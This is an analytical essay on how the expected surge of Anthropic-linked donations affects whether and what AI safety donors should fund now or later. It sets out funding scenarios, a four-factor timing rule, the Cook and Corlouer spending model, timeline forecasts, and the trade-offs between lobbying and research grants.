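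New donors will also need advice, partly because many people will ask them for money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, expects fundraisers to be "knocking down their door". He has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his contacts with their advisers may matter more. On 30 October, Coefficient Giving announced a new head for its advisory work, which it plans to expand. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said he didn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role.

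The share price will keep changing in the meantime. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* that they had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November. Each $1 change in the price changes the value of all the promised shares by about $3 billion. The promised shares lost about $46 billion in value between those two closing prices, around 25 times what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026.

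News reports disagreed about how much Anthropic was worth after the fall. The Straits Times gave $1.5 trillion, while Dagens PS and Mint gave about $1 trillion. The higher figure fits the number of shares. Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares before the listing, which come to $1.4 trillion at $82 each, even without the new shares it sold in the IPO.

### Low, middle and high cases for 2028

The lock-up should be over by 2028, so that should be the first full year in which most employees can give freely. The table shows how much new money AI safety might get that year under three sets of assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative. The first figure in each cell is what the source pays out to all charities that year, and the second is the share that goes to AI safety.

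| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic share price | $40 | $83 | $120 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 2% of its shares; 2% | 4% of its shares; 5% | 6% of its shares; 10% |
| Founders | 1% of pledge; 10% | 3% of pledge; 20% | 8% of pledge; 30% |
| Employees and match | 8% of pledges; 10% | 15% of pledges; 20% | 20% of pledges; 40% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1B; 10% | $2B; 15% | $5B; 20% |

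The payout percentages allow for broken promises and for money that stays in donor-advised funds. In the middle case, for example, the founders' 1.36 billion shares are worth $113 billion. They give 3% of that, or $3.4 billion, and a fifth of the gift, or $678 million, goes to AI safety.

| New money in 2028 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $14M | $141M | $612M |
| Founders | $54M | $678M | $3,921M |
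| Employees and match | $253M | $1,972M | $7,603M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $100M | $300M | $1,000M |
| **AI safety total** | **$0.4B** | **$3.1B** | **$13.1B** |
| All causes | $4.8B | $18.1B | $43.2B |

The high figure is more than 30 times the low one because the differences between their assumptions multiply, even though none of the assumptions is extreme. For example, an employee gives 30 times as much to AI safety in a year if she gives 20% of her pledge instead of 8%, the share price is three times as high, and the fraction of her giving that goes to AI safety is four times as large.

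Manifund expects existing funders, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, to give about $1.6 billion in 2026. If they keep giving that much, the field's total in 2028 would be about $2.0 billion in the low case, $4.7 billion in the middle case and $14.7 billion in the high case. The low case is only about $0.4 billion above the 2026 figure. Even the high case is below the $18 billion needed to restore the ninefold advantage of giving early in Kaufman's example.

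Employees and the company match provide around 60% of the new money in all three cases, even though the founders' pledge is much larger than the two combined. The founders are unlikely to give away most of their wealth within a few years, while many employees will already have moved their shares into donor-advised funds. The total therefore depends most on what employees choose to support. If they gave 40% to AI safety in the middle case instead of 20%, the total would rise from $3.1 billion to $5.1 billion.

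Advisers would struggle to handle the high case. At Coefficient Giving's rate of about $13 million per staff member, the middle case would require roughly 240 more people and the high case about 1,000. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) expected grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion a year soon, and potentially several billion, which is closer to the middle case. To reach $13 billion by 2028, funders would have to make far larger grants or let donors choose grants with much less help.

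The new money will probably be lower in 2027, because many employees can't give for the first few months and some will spend the rest of the year choosing an adviser. If it were half of the middle case, it would be about $1.5 billion.

The best-known outside estimate is much higher because it covers all causes and more companies. In a blog post in May, Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. KSL calls this "napkin math". Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger projected about $40 billion a year in September. That projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and so far only Anthropic has.

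These estimates are twice the middle case's $18 billion for all causes and fairly close to the high case's $43 billion. The two estimates may not be independent, because Ransohoff's post had circulated widely by the time Berger spoke. If donors gave $37 billion a year and about 17% went to AI safety, as in the middle case, the field would receive $6.3 billion a year. A share of 5% would bring $1.9 billion, roughly the whole field's expected funding for 2026. Whether $37 billion in giving would greatly increase AI safety funding therefore depends mostly on the field's share.

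### If AI shares crash

A crash in AI shares would reduce giving from nearly all the new sources at once, and from some existing donors. In a comment on *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, Tallinn wrote that he funds safety work with AI investments and that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have similar policies. Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. This protects them from a conflict of interest, but the nonprofit will have less to give if the shares fall. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies.

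Investors have reasons to worry. After its fall to the IPO price, Anthropic was still worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year, so investors are counting on very fast growth. It has also agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts even if customers spend less than it expects. But it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which makes a sudden bankruptcy like FTX's very unlikely. Grantees would also be in a better position than FTX's were, because an ordinary fall in a share price gives nobody the right to reclaim past donations.

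A common reply is that AI safety needs less money if AI stalls, so donors would lose their wealth just when the field could best manage without it. That is a good answer to one kind of crash, but AI shares can fall for other reasons:

| Why the shares fall | Which donors lose | Need for AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving | Nearly all holders of AI shares | Probably lower |
| High interest rates make data centres too expensive | Nearly all holders of AI shares | Less urgent if progress slows, though existing models remain dangerous |
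| Cheap rivals take Anthropic's customers | Mainly Anthropic shareholders | Higher if more people can use dangerous models |
| An AI disaster leads to strict new rules | Nearly all holders of AI shares | Much higher, especially for policy groups |

The third possibility already worries investors. Chinese developers and others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and Anthropic has warned that competition from these models could force it to cut prices. Safety groups might then have more dangerous models to study while their donors have less money to give.

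Anthropic's shares can fall while other AI companies do well. On 23 November, Nvidia's shares rose 31% after it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and other AI shares recovered too. Anthropic's shares did not, and the next day they fell below their IPO price. Huang strongly supports open-weight models, so his return could hurt Anthropic. A donor who owned a range of AI shares would have done much better that week than one who owned only Anthropic's.

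Donor-advised funds can reduce this risk, although they also delay grants. Once an employee's shares are in the account and free to sell, the fund can sell them and buy safer investments, so the money will be available for later grants even if Anthropic's price collapses. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth doesn't have this protection while they keep their shares, because the gift will shrink if the shares lose value.

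Suppose the field has $4.7 billion in 2028, as in the middle case, and AI shares then fall by three-quarters. If giving from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation fell by the same proportion, it would drop from $3.1 billion to about $0.8 billion. Even if every other donor gave as much as before, the field's budget would halve to $2.4 billion. That would still be more than in 2026, but many groups would already have hired people based on the larger budget. A group that had spent its extra money on computing could cut back within weeks, while one that had doubled its staff would have to lay people off.

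## How to compare a dollar now with a dollar later

A donor who expects AI safety budgets to grow next year, but has seen how fast AI shares can fall, still has to decide whether to give now. She can break the decision into four estimates:

- how much her money will grow in a year if she invests it;
- how likely it is that a gift will still matter by then;
- how much good an extra dollar will do then, compared with now, given what other donors spend;
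- how much better her choices will be after another year of learning.

The product of the four is the good she can expect from a dollar held back for a year, relative to a dollar given today. She should wait only if the product is above 1.

Suppose a donor has $100,000 in AI shares, which grow by 40% to $140,000 in a year. There is a 15% chance that by then a catastrophe has happened, or AI has changed the world so much that gifts no longer matter. That leaves an expected $119,000. Total spending on AI safety also doubles during the year. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, her $119,000 does only as much good as $59,500 would have done a year earlier. She has also learned enough to pick projects that are 20% better, which raises the figure to $71,400. Multiplying the four factors gives 1.40 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 1.20, or about 0.71, which is less than 1,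 so she should give now.

If other donors spend the same amount next year as this year, the third factor is 1 instead of 0.50. The product is then about 1.43, so she should wait.

### What other donors spend

The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the other three as they were when spending doubled.

| Factor | First example | Range tried | Product | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment return | 40% | 5% to 100% | 0.54 to 1.02 | 96% |
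| Chance that money still matters | 85% | 70% to 98% | 0.59 to 0.82 | Impossible (119%) |
| Growth in total spending | 100% | 200% to 0% | 0.48 to 1.43 | 43% |
| Gain from learning | 20% | 0% to 50% | 0.60 to 0.89 | 68% |

The answer depends mostly on other donors' spending. Even if the donor doubled her money in a year, she would barely break even, and even if she were certain that money will still matter, the product would rise only to 0.84.

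With these numbers, she should give now if she expects the field's total to grow by more than 43%, from Manifund's figure of $1.85 billion for 2026 to above about $2.6 billion in 2027. In the middle case for new money from AI companies, the 2027 total would be roughly $3.1 billion and the product would be 0.85, so she should give now. In the low case, the total would hardly change, and she should wait.

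The relevant total for a donor is how much others will spend on the work she wants to fund. If she supports campaigns that Anthropic's employees are likely to avoid, their new money may not reach her grantees, in which case other donors' spending gives her no reason to give sooner.

The answer also depends on how quickly good projects run out. The example assumes that doubling AI safety giving would roughly halve the effect of the last dollar, which is one guess from within the field. If the value of a dollar were instead inversely proportional to the square root of total spending, doubling the total would cut that value by only 29%. The product would then be 1.01, making giving now and giving later about equally good.

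People disagree most about the investment return. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) uses 5% a year after inflation. A reader thought 50–100% was reasonable for funds that bet on AI, arguing that AI, robotics and chips might grow from about 3% of the world's capital to nearly all of it. That would be a 30-fold gain over roughly a decade, or about 40% a year. Dickens replied that other investors can see the same record, and that shares that do especially well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. A donor may not need to settle this, because she would make the same decisions at 5% as at 40%. At 5%, the product is 0.54 if spending doubles and 1.07 if it stays the same.

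If other donors hold the same shares, she should also adjust total spending when she changes the return. If their giving rises in proportion to her investments, the two factors cancel out, leaving 0.85 × 1.20, or 1.02, however well the shares do.

The same arithmetic helps show where MacAskill disagrees with Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. In Manifund's example, waiting shrinks a donor's share of all philanthropy from half to 1%. If impact is proportional to that share, the donor does a fiftieth as much good by waiting. MacAskill expects AI to make work far cheaper by then, but this doesn't help if impact depends only on the donor's share, because everyone else's money buys more work too. His argument requires good projects to run out more slowly than proportional impact implies, which might happen if AI labour removes the shortage of staff.

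### Keeping the freedom to choose

A 20% gain from learning could mean a one-in-five chance of finding a project that does twice as much good per dollar. The made-up example from the donor who regretted using a donor-advised fund gives a similar figure. In that example, a donor committed to one cause needed a 70% return to break even, while one free to change her mind needed 40%. Dividing 1.70 by 1.40 gives about 1.21, so the gain from learning is about 21%.

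For the committed donor, a dollar given later does 59% as much good as a dollar given now (1 ÷ 1.70). This figure accounts for both the chance that the later dollar still matters and the effect of other donors' spending. If the expected return is 50%, she should give now and the flexible donor should wait.

The first example in this section is less favourable to waiting. In that example, a later dollar does only 43% as much good as a dollar now, before counting what the donor learns by waiting. To break even, a donor who waits needs a return of 135% if committed to one cause, or 96% if free to switch.

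One reader questioned whether waiting had taught the donor anything. The donor had postponed the choice by putting money into a donor-advised fund. Someone who had to choose that year might have investigated more and noticed the political opportunities that the fund couldn't pay for. Another reader suggested listing the questions whose answers would most change one's plans, and paying for work that could answer them. Both replies suggest counting only what a donor would learn by waiting but not by giving, which could be close to nothing for a donor who has no plans to investigate.

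### Growth and obsolescence

Giving early can also be worth more because it helps the recipient grow. Suppose $100,000 pays for a research group's first manager, whose work makes the $300,000 that other donors give the group next year do 10% more good. That adds the equivalent of $30,000 to the gift, or about $26,000 after allowing for the 15% chance that it no longer matters. A dollar given now is then worth 1.26 instead of 1, so the donor should divide the product by 1.26. If other donors' spending stays the same, the result falls from 1.43 to 1.14, and waiting is still better. Giving now would match waiting if helping the group grow added 43% to the gift's value.

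A gift made next year would also help the group grow, so waiting loses only one year of growth. The donor can't take credit for the whole $300,000 either, because other donors could have spent it elsewhere.

MacAskill accepts much of this argument. Manifund quotes him as saying that spending now to be able to give "more and more effectively, faster" at the crucial time will often look better than ordinary grants or investing. Manifund replies that ordinary grants mostly do this already, because new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust.

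Some work loses value as AI changes, which favours waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause AI development, but its mathematics also applies to research grants. In its model, safety knowledge becomes less useful as AI becomes more capable. If a given step in capability halves the value of existing knowledge, then after that step, earlier research is worth half as much as the same research done later. For a donor who cares only about the later period, this would double the product from 0.71 to 1.43 and reverse the decision in favour of waiting. But early research also protects people before the step, and a donor who ignores that benefit will wait too long.

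### Cook and Corlouer's model

The rule works for a donor too small to change the field's total. A funder that supplies much of the total needs a schedule for several years, because its own spending makes its next dollar less valuable. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model for finding such a schedule.

In one model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness at the time it arrives, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the best overall chance of a good outcome, weighting each year by the probability that AGI arrives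 then.

A stripped-down version, without influence, needs three formulas:

- money: dM/dt = rM − x
- research: dR/dt = x^0.3
- chance of success if AGI arrives now: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀)))

M is the funder's money, r the investment return, x the spending rate and R the stock of research. R₀ is the amount of research that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the spending rate produces only 23% more research. Cook and Corlouer use 0.2 for influence, so doubling the spending rate there produces 15% more influence.

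These exponents imply slightly weaker diminishing returns than the first example in this section. When spending doubles, an extra dollar of research funding does 62% as much as before, instead of 50%. The product is then 0.88, which still favours giving now.

Their other inputs include $4 billion of starting money and a growth rate that falls from 20% a year to 8.5%. They assume that influence loses half its value every 2.8 years and that research loses about 3% a year. The table shows the average share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Where they give more than one figure for a case, the table shows the range.

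| Even chance of AGI by | Easy: 25% chance of success if AGI came in 2022 | Medium: 10% | Hard: 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

They estimated that the field was then spending at most 3% a year. Following the best schedule instead of spending 4% a year forever would raise the chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 date, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 date. These gains are relative, so a 39% gain would raise a 10% chance to about 14%.

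The hard column has both the highest and some of the lowest rates, probably because of the S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard, a little preparation achieves almost nothing. A funder with little time has to spend heavily to get near the steep part of the curve, while one with decades can save up first.

### Criticisms of the high rates

The inputs, around 40 of them, are guesses. Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The estimate of starting money relied on a total of $32.3 billion for effective altruism, $17 billion of which was Sam Bankman-Fried's. Cook and Corlouer published on 24 October 2022, 18 days before Bankman-Fried's company FTX filed for bankruptcy, so the estimate was out of date almost immediately. When they tested halving the starting money, the chance of success fell from about 32% to 22%.

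In November 2022 Cook replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and ran many simulations. With these ranges, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. He cautioned that he had used few samples. These rates are more useful than the 35%, since no funder knows that AGI is near and that safety is hard. They are still higher than the rate at which the field was spending.

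An early reader thought the approach was sound for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget. Anyone who controls only part of it has to predict how other donors will react, which makes this a game theory problem, as in Trammell's work on patient philanthropy. The reader also found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One concerned the value of money spent during the "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming. That value wrongly depended on whether money was counted in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so this mistake doesn't affect them. It does cast doubt on a side result that spending 10% of the money during a six-month alarm would improve the outcome by 36%.

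Other readers objected more simply that lowering the funding bar far enough to spend so much would obviously be a bad idea. In the model, there is always another project to fund that is only slightly worse than the last. In reality, a funder might run out of projects that do any good, or damage the field's reputation by wasting money.

Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest omission was safety research that other people pay for. The model also assumes that the funder's capital grows smoothly and that no new donors arrive. After some early experiments with a steady flow of new funders, they doubted that including it would change their advice much. This is hard to reconcile with the four-factor rule, where the answer depends on new money. The difference may be partly because their funder also controls the new money, but the sums now expected are also much larger than any they would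 have considered in 2022.

It is hard to say whether the field now spends at the suggested rates. Before Anthropic's listing, people guessed that $40 billion to over $100 billion would eventually go to AI safety, mostly in Anthropic shares. Manifund's $1.85 billion would be between 2% and 5% of that. At 8%, the field would be spending at least $3.2 billion a year. It couldn't have spent that much in 2026, even with enough good projects, because most of the shares could not yet be sold.

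### Newer models

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the same model to estimate how much a funder gains from better forecasts. He compared a short timeline, with an even chance of AGI by 2027, and a medium one, with an even chance by 2039. A funder who is nearly certain of the medium timeline and then becomes convinced of the short one can improve her chance of success by 35–40% by changing her schedule. The opposite change in belief gains about 20%. But a funder who is already unsure between the two gains almost nothing from adjusting her schedule when she moves from 40% to 60% confidence in the short timeline, because the best schedule barely changes.

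Dickens published a much simpler model in May 2026 to decide how fast to empty his own donor-advised fund. He wants to give the same amount every year until the singularity, his name for the point after which his money no longer matters. He chose an even rate because he doesn't know whether the compounding of early gifts outweighs the better information behind later ones.

If he knew the singularity was five years away, he would give 20% of the fund each year. If it were ten years away, he would give 10%. If the two are equally likely, he applies each plan to half of the money, giving 15% of the original fund each year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. If the singularity comes after five years, he will have given away 75%, and the other 25% will have been useless.

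The same method works with any forecast. For each future year, he divides the probability that the singularity comes that year by the number of years until then. The gift for each year is the sum of these figures from that year onwards. If the singularity has an even chance of coming within seven years, he should give about 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that. He recommends redoing the calculation before every gift, since each year without a singularity changes the forecast.

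Dickens left out investment returns and other donors' spending, so his 20% figure covers less than the four-factor rule does. It is a reasonable starting point for a donor who can't tell whether to wait or hurry. A donor who strongly expects total spending to double has a reason to give more than 20% this year.

Models also differ on whether money has any use after AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assigns some value to capital left over then. An earlier draft assigned it none and recommended much higher spending, including, under some conditions, using up the whole budget by a certain point. In both versions, shorter timelines mean faster spending.

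### Fast and slow forecasts

Donors who use published forecasts to time their giving have to check what each one predicts. Some forecasters predict when an AI system will first match people at most tasks, others predict when the economy will be transformed, and Dickens predicts when his gifts will stop mattering. These events could be years apart. MacAskill and Davidson argue that AGI shouldn't count as a hard deadline for spending. If there is a 10% chance of AGI next year, and gifts would still matter in half of those cases, the chance that a gift still matters is 95%, not 90%.

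At the fast end of the forecasts, some leaders of the top AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April. Forecasts from several independent methods have moved earlier, and the gap between optimistic and pessimistic projections has narrowed. The review treats this as a reason for serious planning, not as proof that transformative AI is imminent. Company leaders also benefit when investors believe that AGI is close. Kaufman's timeline is almost as short, with a 55% chance that AI will have substantially changed the world by 2028.

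For a slow timeline, a donor could use the 2050 date from Cook and Corlouer's scenarios, with a 75% chance of AGI by 2075. That timeline was less unusual when they chose it. In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, with a one-in-four chance that it would come after 2072.

The next table shows the spending rates for each view. The fastest and slowest rates come from Dickens's method, using a range of possible dates that fits his 20% figure.

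| Even chance of arrival within | Who holds a view like this | Dickens's method, first year | Cook and Corlouer, average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | AI-company leaders who forecast 2026–2029 | About 55% | No case this fast |
| 7–8 years | Dickens, in May 2026 | About 20% | 25–35% |
| 24–28 years | A donor who expects AGI around 2050 | About 6% | 5–15% |

The two methods give fairly similar rates, although Dickens's figures are shares of the starting amount and Cook and Corlouer's are shares of the remaining money, which keeps growing.

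If the chance of arrival is the same every year and arrival ends the usefulness of money, each view of when it will happen implies a chance that money still matters after one year. The 85% in the first example corresponds to an even chance of arrival within a little over four years. The last column below applies the four-factor rule to a five-year wait, assuming returns of 10% a year, no change in total spending and a 40% gain from learning.

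| Even chance within | Money still matters after a year | One year, spending doubles | One year, spending unchanged | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | 0.59 | 1.19 | 0.40 |
| 7 years | 91% | 0.76 | 1.52 | 1.37 |
| 24 years | 97% | 0.82 | 1.63 | 1.95 |

A donor's forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't affect whether she should wait one year to give. Whether she expects AGI in two years or in 24, she should give now if spending is about to double and wait if it isn't. But the forecast matters a great deal for a five-year wait, which would cut the value of her money by more than half if she expects AGI in two years and nearly double it if she expects AGI in 24.

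Even that donor shouldn't hold back everything. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some work that is useful mainly on long timelines loses value if it is postponed. One of its examples is building a strong AI safety field in China, which would probably take a long time.

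## What a short window changes in what gets funded

Delay harms some projects far more than others. So a donor who thinks new money, a political decision or transformative AI is about to close a funding window has to rethink what she funds as well as when. For each project, she can ask how long it takes to build, whether later money could replace early money, and whether it matters who the donor is.

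The table applies these tests to four projects. The times are rough guesses.

| Project | Time to build | Could later money replace early money? | Does it matter who gives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training programme | About a year, plus another before graduates do much | Partly, by paying for larger classes | Rarely |
| New group that evaluates AI models | One to three years | No, because it needs a track record | Yes, because it must be independent of AI companies |
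| Lobbying organisation | Years to earn trust | Not once a vote has passed | Yes, for legal and political reasons |
| Large compute purchase | Weeks | Mostly | Rarely |

Computing is the easiest of the four to postpone. If its price falls by a third in a year, $10 million buys 50% more of it next year. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why donors might want to buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion. Coefficient Giving, however, is encouraging its grantees to budget more for computing now. Both approaches can make sense, because an experiment that decides what researchers try next has to happen early, while routine work can wait for cheaper computing or better AI systems.

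A new evaluation group can't wait as easily. It needs time to hire, get access to companies' models and show that its tests are reliable. If it should have started building that record in 2027, funding that arrives in 2029 can't make up for the lost two years. Some of the later money may also come from donors it can't accept money from. METR, for instance, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation.

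How soon transformative AI arrives matters most for training programmes. Suppose a new programme takes a year to set up and a year to train a class of 50 people, who then need another year of experience before their research is useful. The table shows how many years of useful research the graduates would do in total before transformative AI arrives.

| What the donor funds | AI arrives at the end of 2030 | AI arrives at the end of 2035 |
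|---|---|---|
| 50 extra places a year at an existing programme, from 2027 | 150 | 1,400 |
| A new programme, founded in 2027 | 50 | 1,050 |
| A new programme, founded in 2028 | 0 | 750 |

Founding a programme now achieves three-quarters as much as expanding an existing one if AI arrives in 2035, but only a third as much if it arrives in 2030. A donor who is hurrying because AI may arrive soon should therefore usually expand existing programmes. There is more reason to start something new if the donor is hurrying because richer donors are coming, since the richer donors can easily pay for expansion later.

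### Starting groups and leaving their growth to others

The people who most want small donors to act quickly think small donors should mainly help start new organisations. A good group created in 2026 gives new foundations another option in 2028, when they are looking for existing groups to expand. Small donors can also try many approaches at once.

It is easy to exaggerate how much this achieves, because later funders would otherwise have spent their money on something else. Suppose a donor gives $500,000 each to 20 new groups, $10 million in total, and two of them later attract $20 million each. If the later funders' other options were 80% as good, her groups improved the use of that $40 million by the equivalent of $8 million. That is less than she spent, so the early grants would also have to do some good of their own to be worth making. If the other options were only half as good, the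 gain would be $20 million. Starting groups is therefore most valuable when large funders are short of good projects. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, suggests they are.

Some larger funders are also trying to start new work quickly. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, and argues that their window for doing so is closing. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Astralis says the first application should take under an hour, but a final decision can take eight weeks.

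Speed makes bad hires more likely. Jacob Tsimerman's new institute, announced in September, aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to reach 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. It will have to hire many of them before anyone knows whether mathematicians new to AI safety can do useful work on it. If each costs $300,000 a year, 100 would cost $30 million a year, three times Coefficient Giving's initial grant.

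In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worries that the field may be returning to the "freewheeling" regranting of 2022. Young sets aside FTX's fraud and asks which grants did harm and what Lightcone Commons could do better. These questions are worth asking before the new money arrives, because FTX's collapse drew attention away from whether the Future Fund had chosen its projects well. A donor can reduce the risk of funding a poor project by starting with a small team and paying for more staff only after the first results.

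### Preparing existing groups to grow

Established groups can use money sooner, but many need managers and better systems before they can grow. Coefficient Giving doesn't think every organisation should grow, but it asks its strongest grantees how they could achieve more with larger budgets, including by paying higher salaries. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with its new grant, which is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years.

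Some of the most useful preparation is cheap. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving urged groups to expect more press attention and to start investing in "high-integrity conduct". That might mean hiring someone to handle legal compliance, writing rules on conflicts of interest, and checking whether new recruits have mistreated people in earlier jobs. A group of ten can often manage without these things, but a group of 50 that skips them can damage the whole field's reputation.

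The main danger is that a group takes on commitments that outlast the money. Suppose it gets a $4 million gift and hires 20 people at $200,000 each. After a year, it needs another $4 million to keep them for a second. If it hires ten people instead, the gift lasts two years, and the group has twice as long to find the next donor. Higher salaries create a similar problem, because few groups can cut pay without losing staff.

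In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) discusses how likely such a shortfall is, asking about the chance that leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He wrote the questions in October, collected comments from about five people, and published them on 26 November for Funding Strategy Week, a yearly discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10% and said they would have guessed higher. Chen noted that such a loss could have causes other than slower AI progress, such as the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival.

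A 10% risk is a reason for a group to keep a reserve, especially since a crash would hit most other donors too, but probably not a reason to stop growing.

The week is mainly useful for this kind of discussion, since the forum raises little money directly. The EA Forum's *Funding Strategy Week (2025)* page says that organisations that posted during the previous year's giving season raised $130,000 to $150,000 in total as a result.

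### Lobbying groups and campaigns

People who favour political giving argue that research makes AI safer only if companies use it, while a law can require every company to use it. They therefore want individual donors to prioritise 501(c)(4) groups, which most foundations and donor-advised funds rarely or never support.

A gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the donor more than an equal gift to a 501(c)(3). Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3). Under the rules that began in 2026, she can't deduct the first 0.5% of her income, or $25,000, and federal tax relief on the rest is capped at 35%. She saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs her $658,750. If she spends the same amount of her own money on a 501(c)(4), the group gets only $658,750. The 501(c)(4) therefore has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

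Lobbying compares much worse for many Anthropic employees because the company's match covers only 501(c)(3) groups. A long-serving employee who gives $1 million in matched shares can send $4 million to research groups, so a lobbying group that got $658,750 would have to do about six times as much good per dollar to match that. It would have to do even better if she owed tax on shares she sold to make the gift. The match pushes new money towards research and away from lobbying, even if employees have no preference between them. An employee who has used up her match, or a donor who works elsewhere, is better placed to fund lobbying.

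Small donors have an even stronger reason to give to candidates, because the law caps those gifts. Astral Codex Ten says that billionaires have "most of the obvious things covered" but that candidates especially still need small donors. One adviser to political donors estimates that gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s, but this is one person's judgement. Gifts to candidates also become public, along with the donor's name and the amount.

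The donor's identity can reduce the value of a gift to a candidate as well as increase it. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused effective altruism of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and that the president's adviser David Sacks described groups tied to it as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". An opponent could easily attack a Republican for accepting money from well-known effective altruists.

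In *The Flood*, published before Anthropic's listing, Leicht supports more political spending but fears that too much of it will reach too few groups. His main example is a draft bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, both members of Congress. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre, but also overridden many state laws. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan.

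Leicht accepts that the groups had reasons to wait for a better deal, and says he is biased because he liked the draft. He worries that other politicians who care about safety will be less willing to propose compromises if they expect the same treatment. Giving more money to the same few groups would make this worse. He wants donors to fund new groups with different tactics and political allies. These groups could take years to earn trust, so donors would have to start long before the votes they hope to influence.

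A simpler objection to using tax status as a guide is that several 501(c)(3) groups also campaign publicly about AI, and some of them are short of money too. A donor who wants stricter rules should ask which campaign is likely to work before checking what kind of gift it can accept.

### Coefficient Giving's short-timelines team

If every donor favoured projects that pay off within two years, nobody would fund the researchers and ideas that the field will need if AI takes longer to develop. Mathematical theory and other research with uncertain uses would probably lose the most funding.

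In 2025, Claire Zabel launched a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what the organisation should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The organisation's other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across a range of possible arrival dates. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks that most of the organisation's work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer to arrive.

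The made-up numbers below show why this division may help. Each project costs the same, and the last three columns give the average good it does at three probabilities that AI arrives soon.

| Project | Good if AI comes soon | Good if AI comes late | 40% chance of soon | 55% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick policy campaign | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Expanding an evaluation group | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
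| Theory institute | 1 | 12 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

A grantmaker who thinks there is a 55% chance of a short window would choose the evaluation group, which is useful whether the window is short or long. But if the field already has plenty of money for evaluations, the next dollar does less good there, and the other two projects become attractive. Staff who choose within one subject might miss the policy campaign because it ranks second on average, but a team that looks only at short timelines would find it.

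Coefficient Giving's announcement gives no separate budget for Zabel's team, so outsiders can't tell how much of the billion dollars Coefficient expects to commit this year depends on AI arriving soon.

### Moving money forward in time

A donor may want to give now but have most of her wealth in shares she can't sell for six months. She could borrow $500,000 at 10% a year, give it away, and repay the loan by selling shares when the six months are up. She would pay $25,000 in interest, so borrowing is worthwhile if the delay would reduce the value of the gift by more than 5%.

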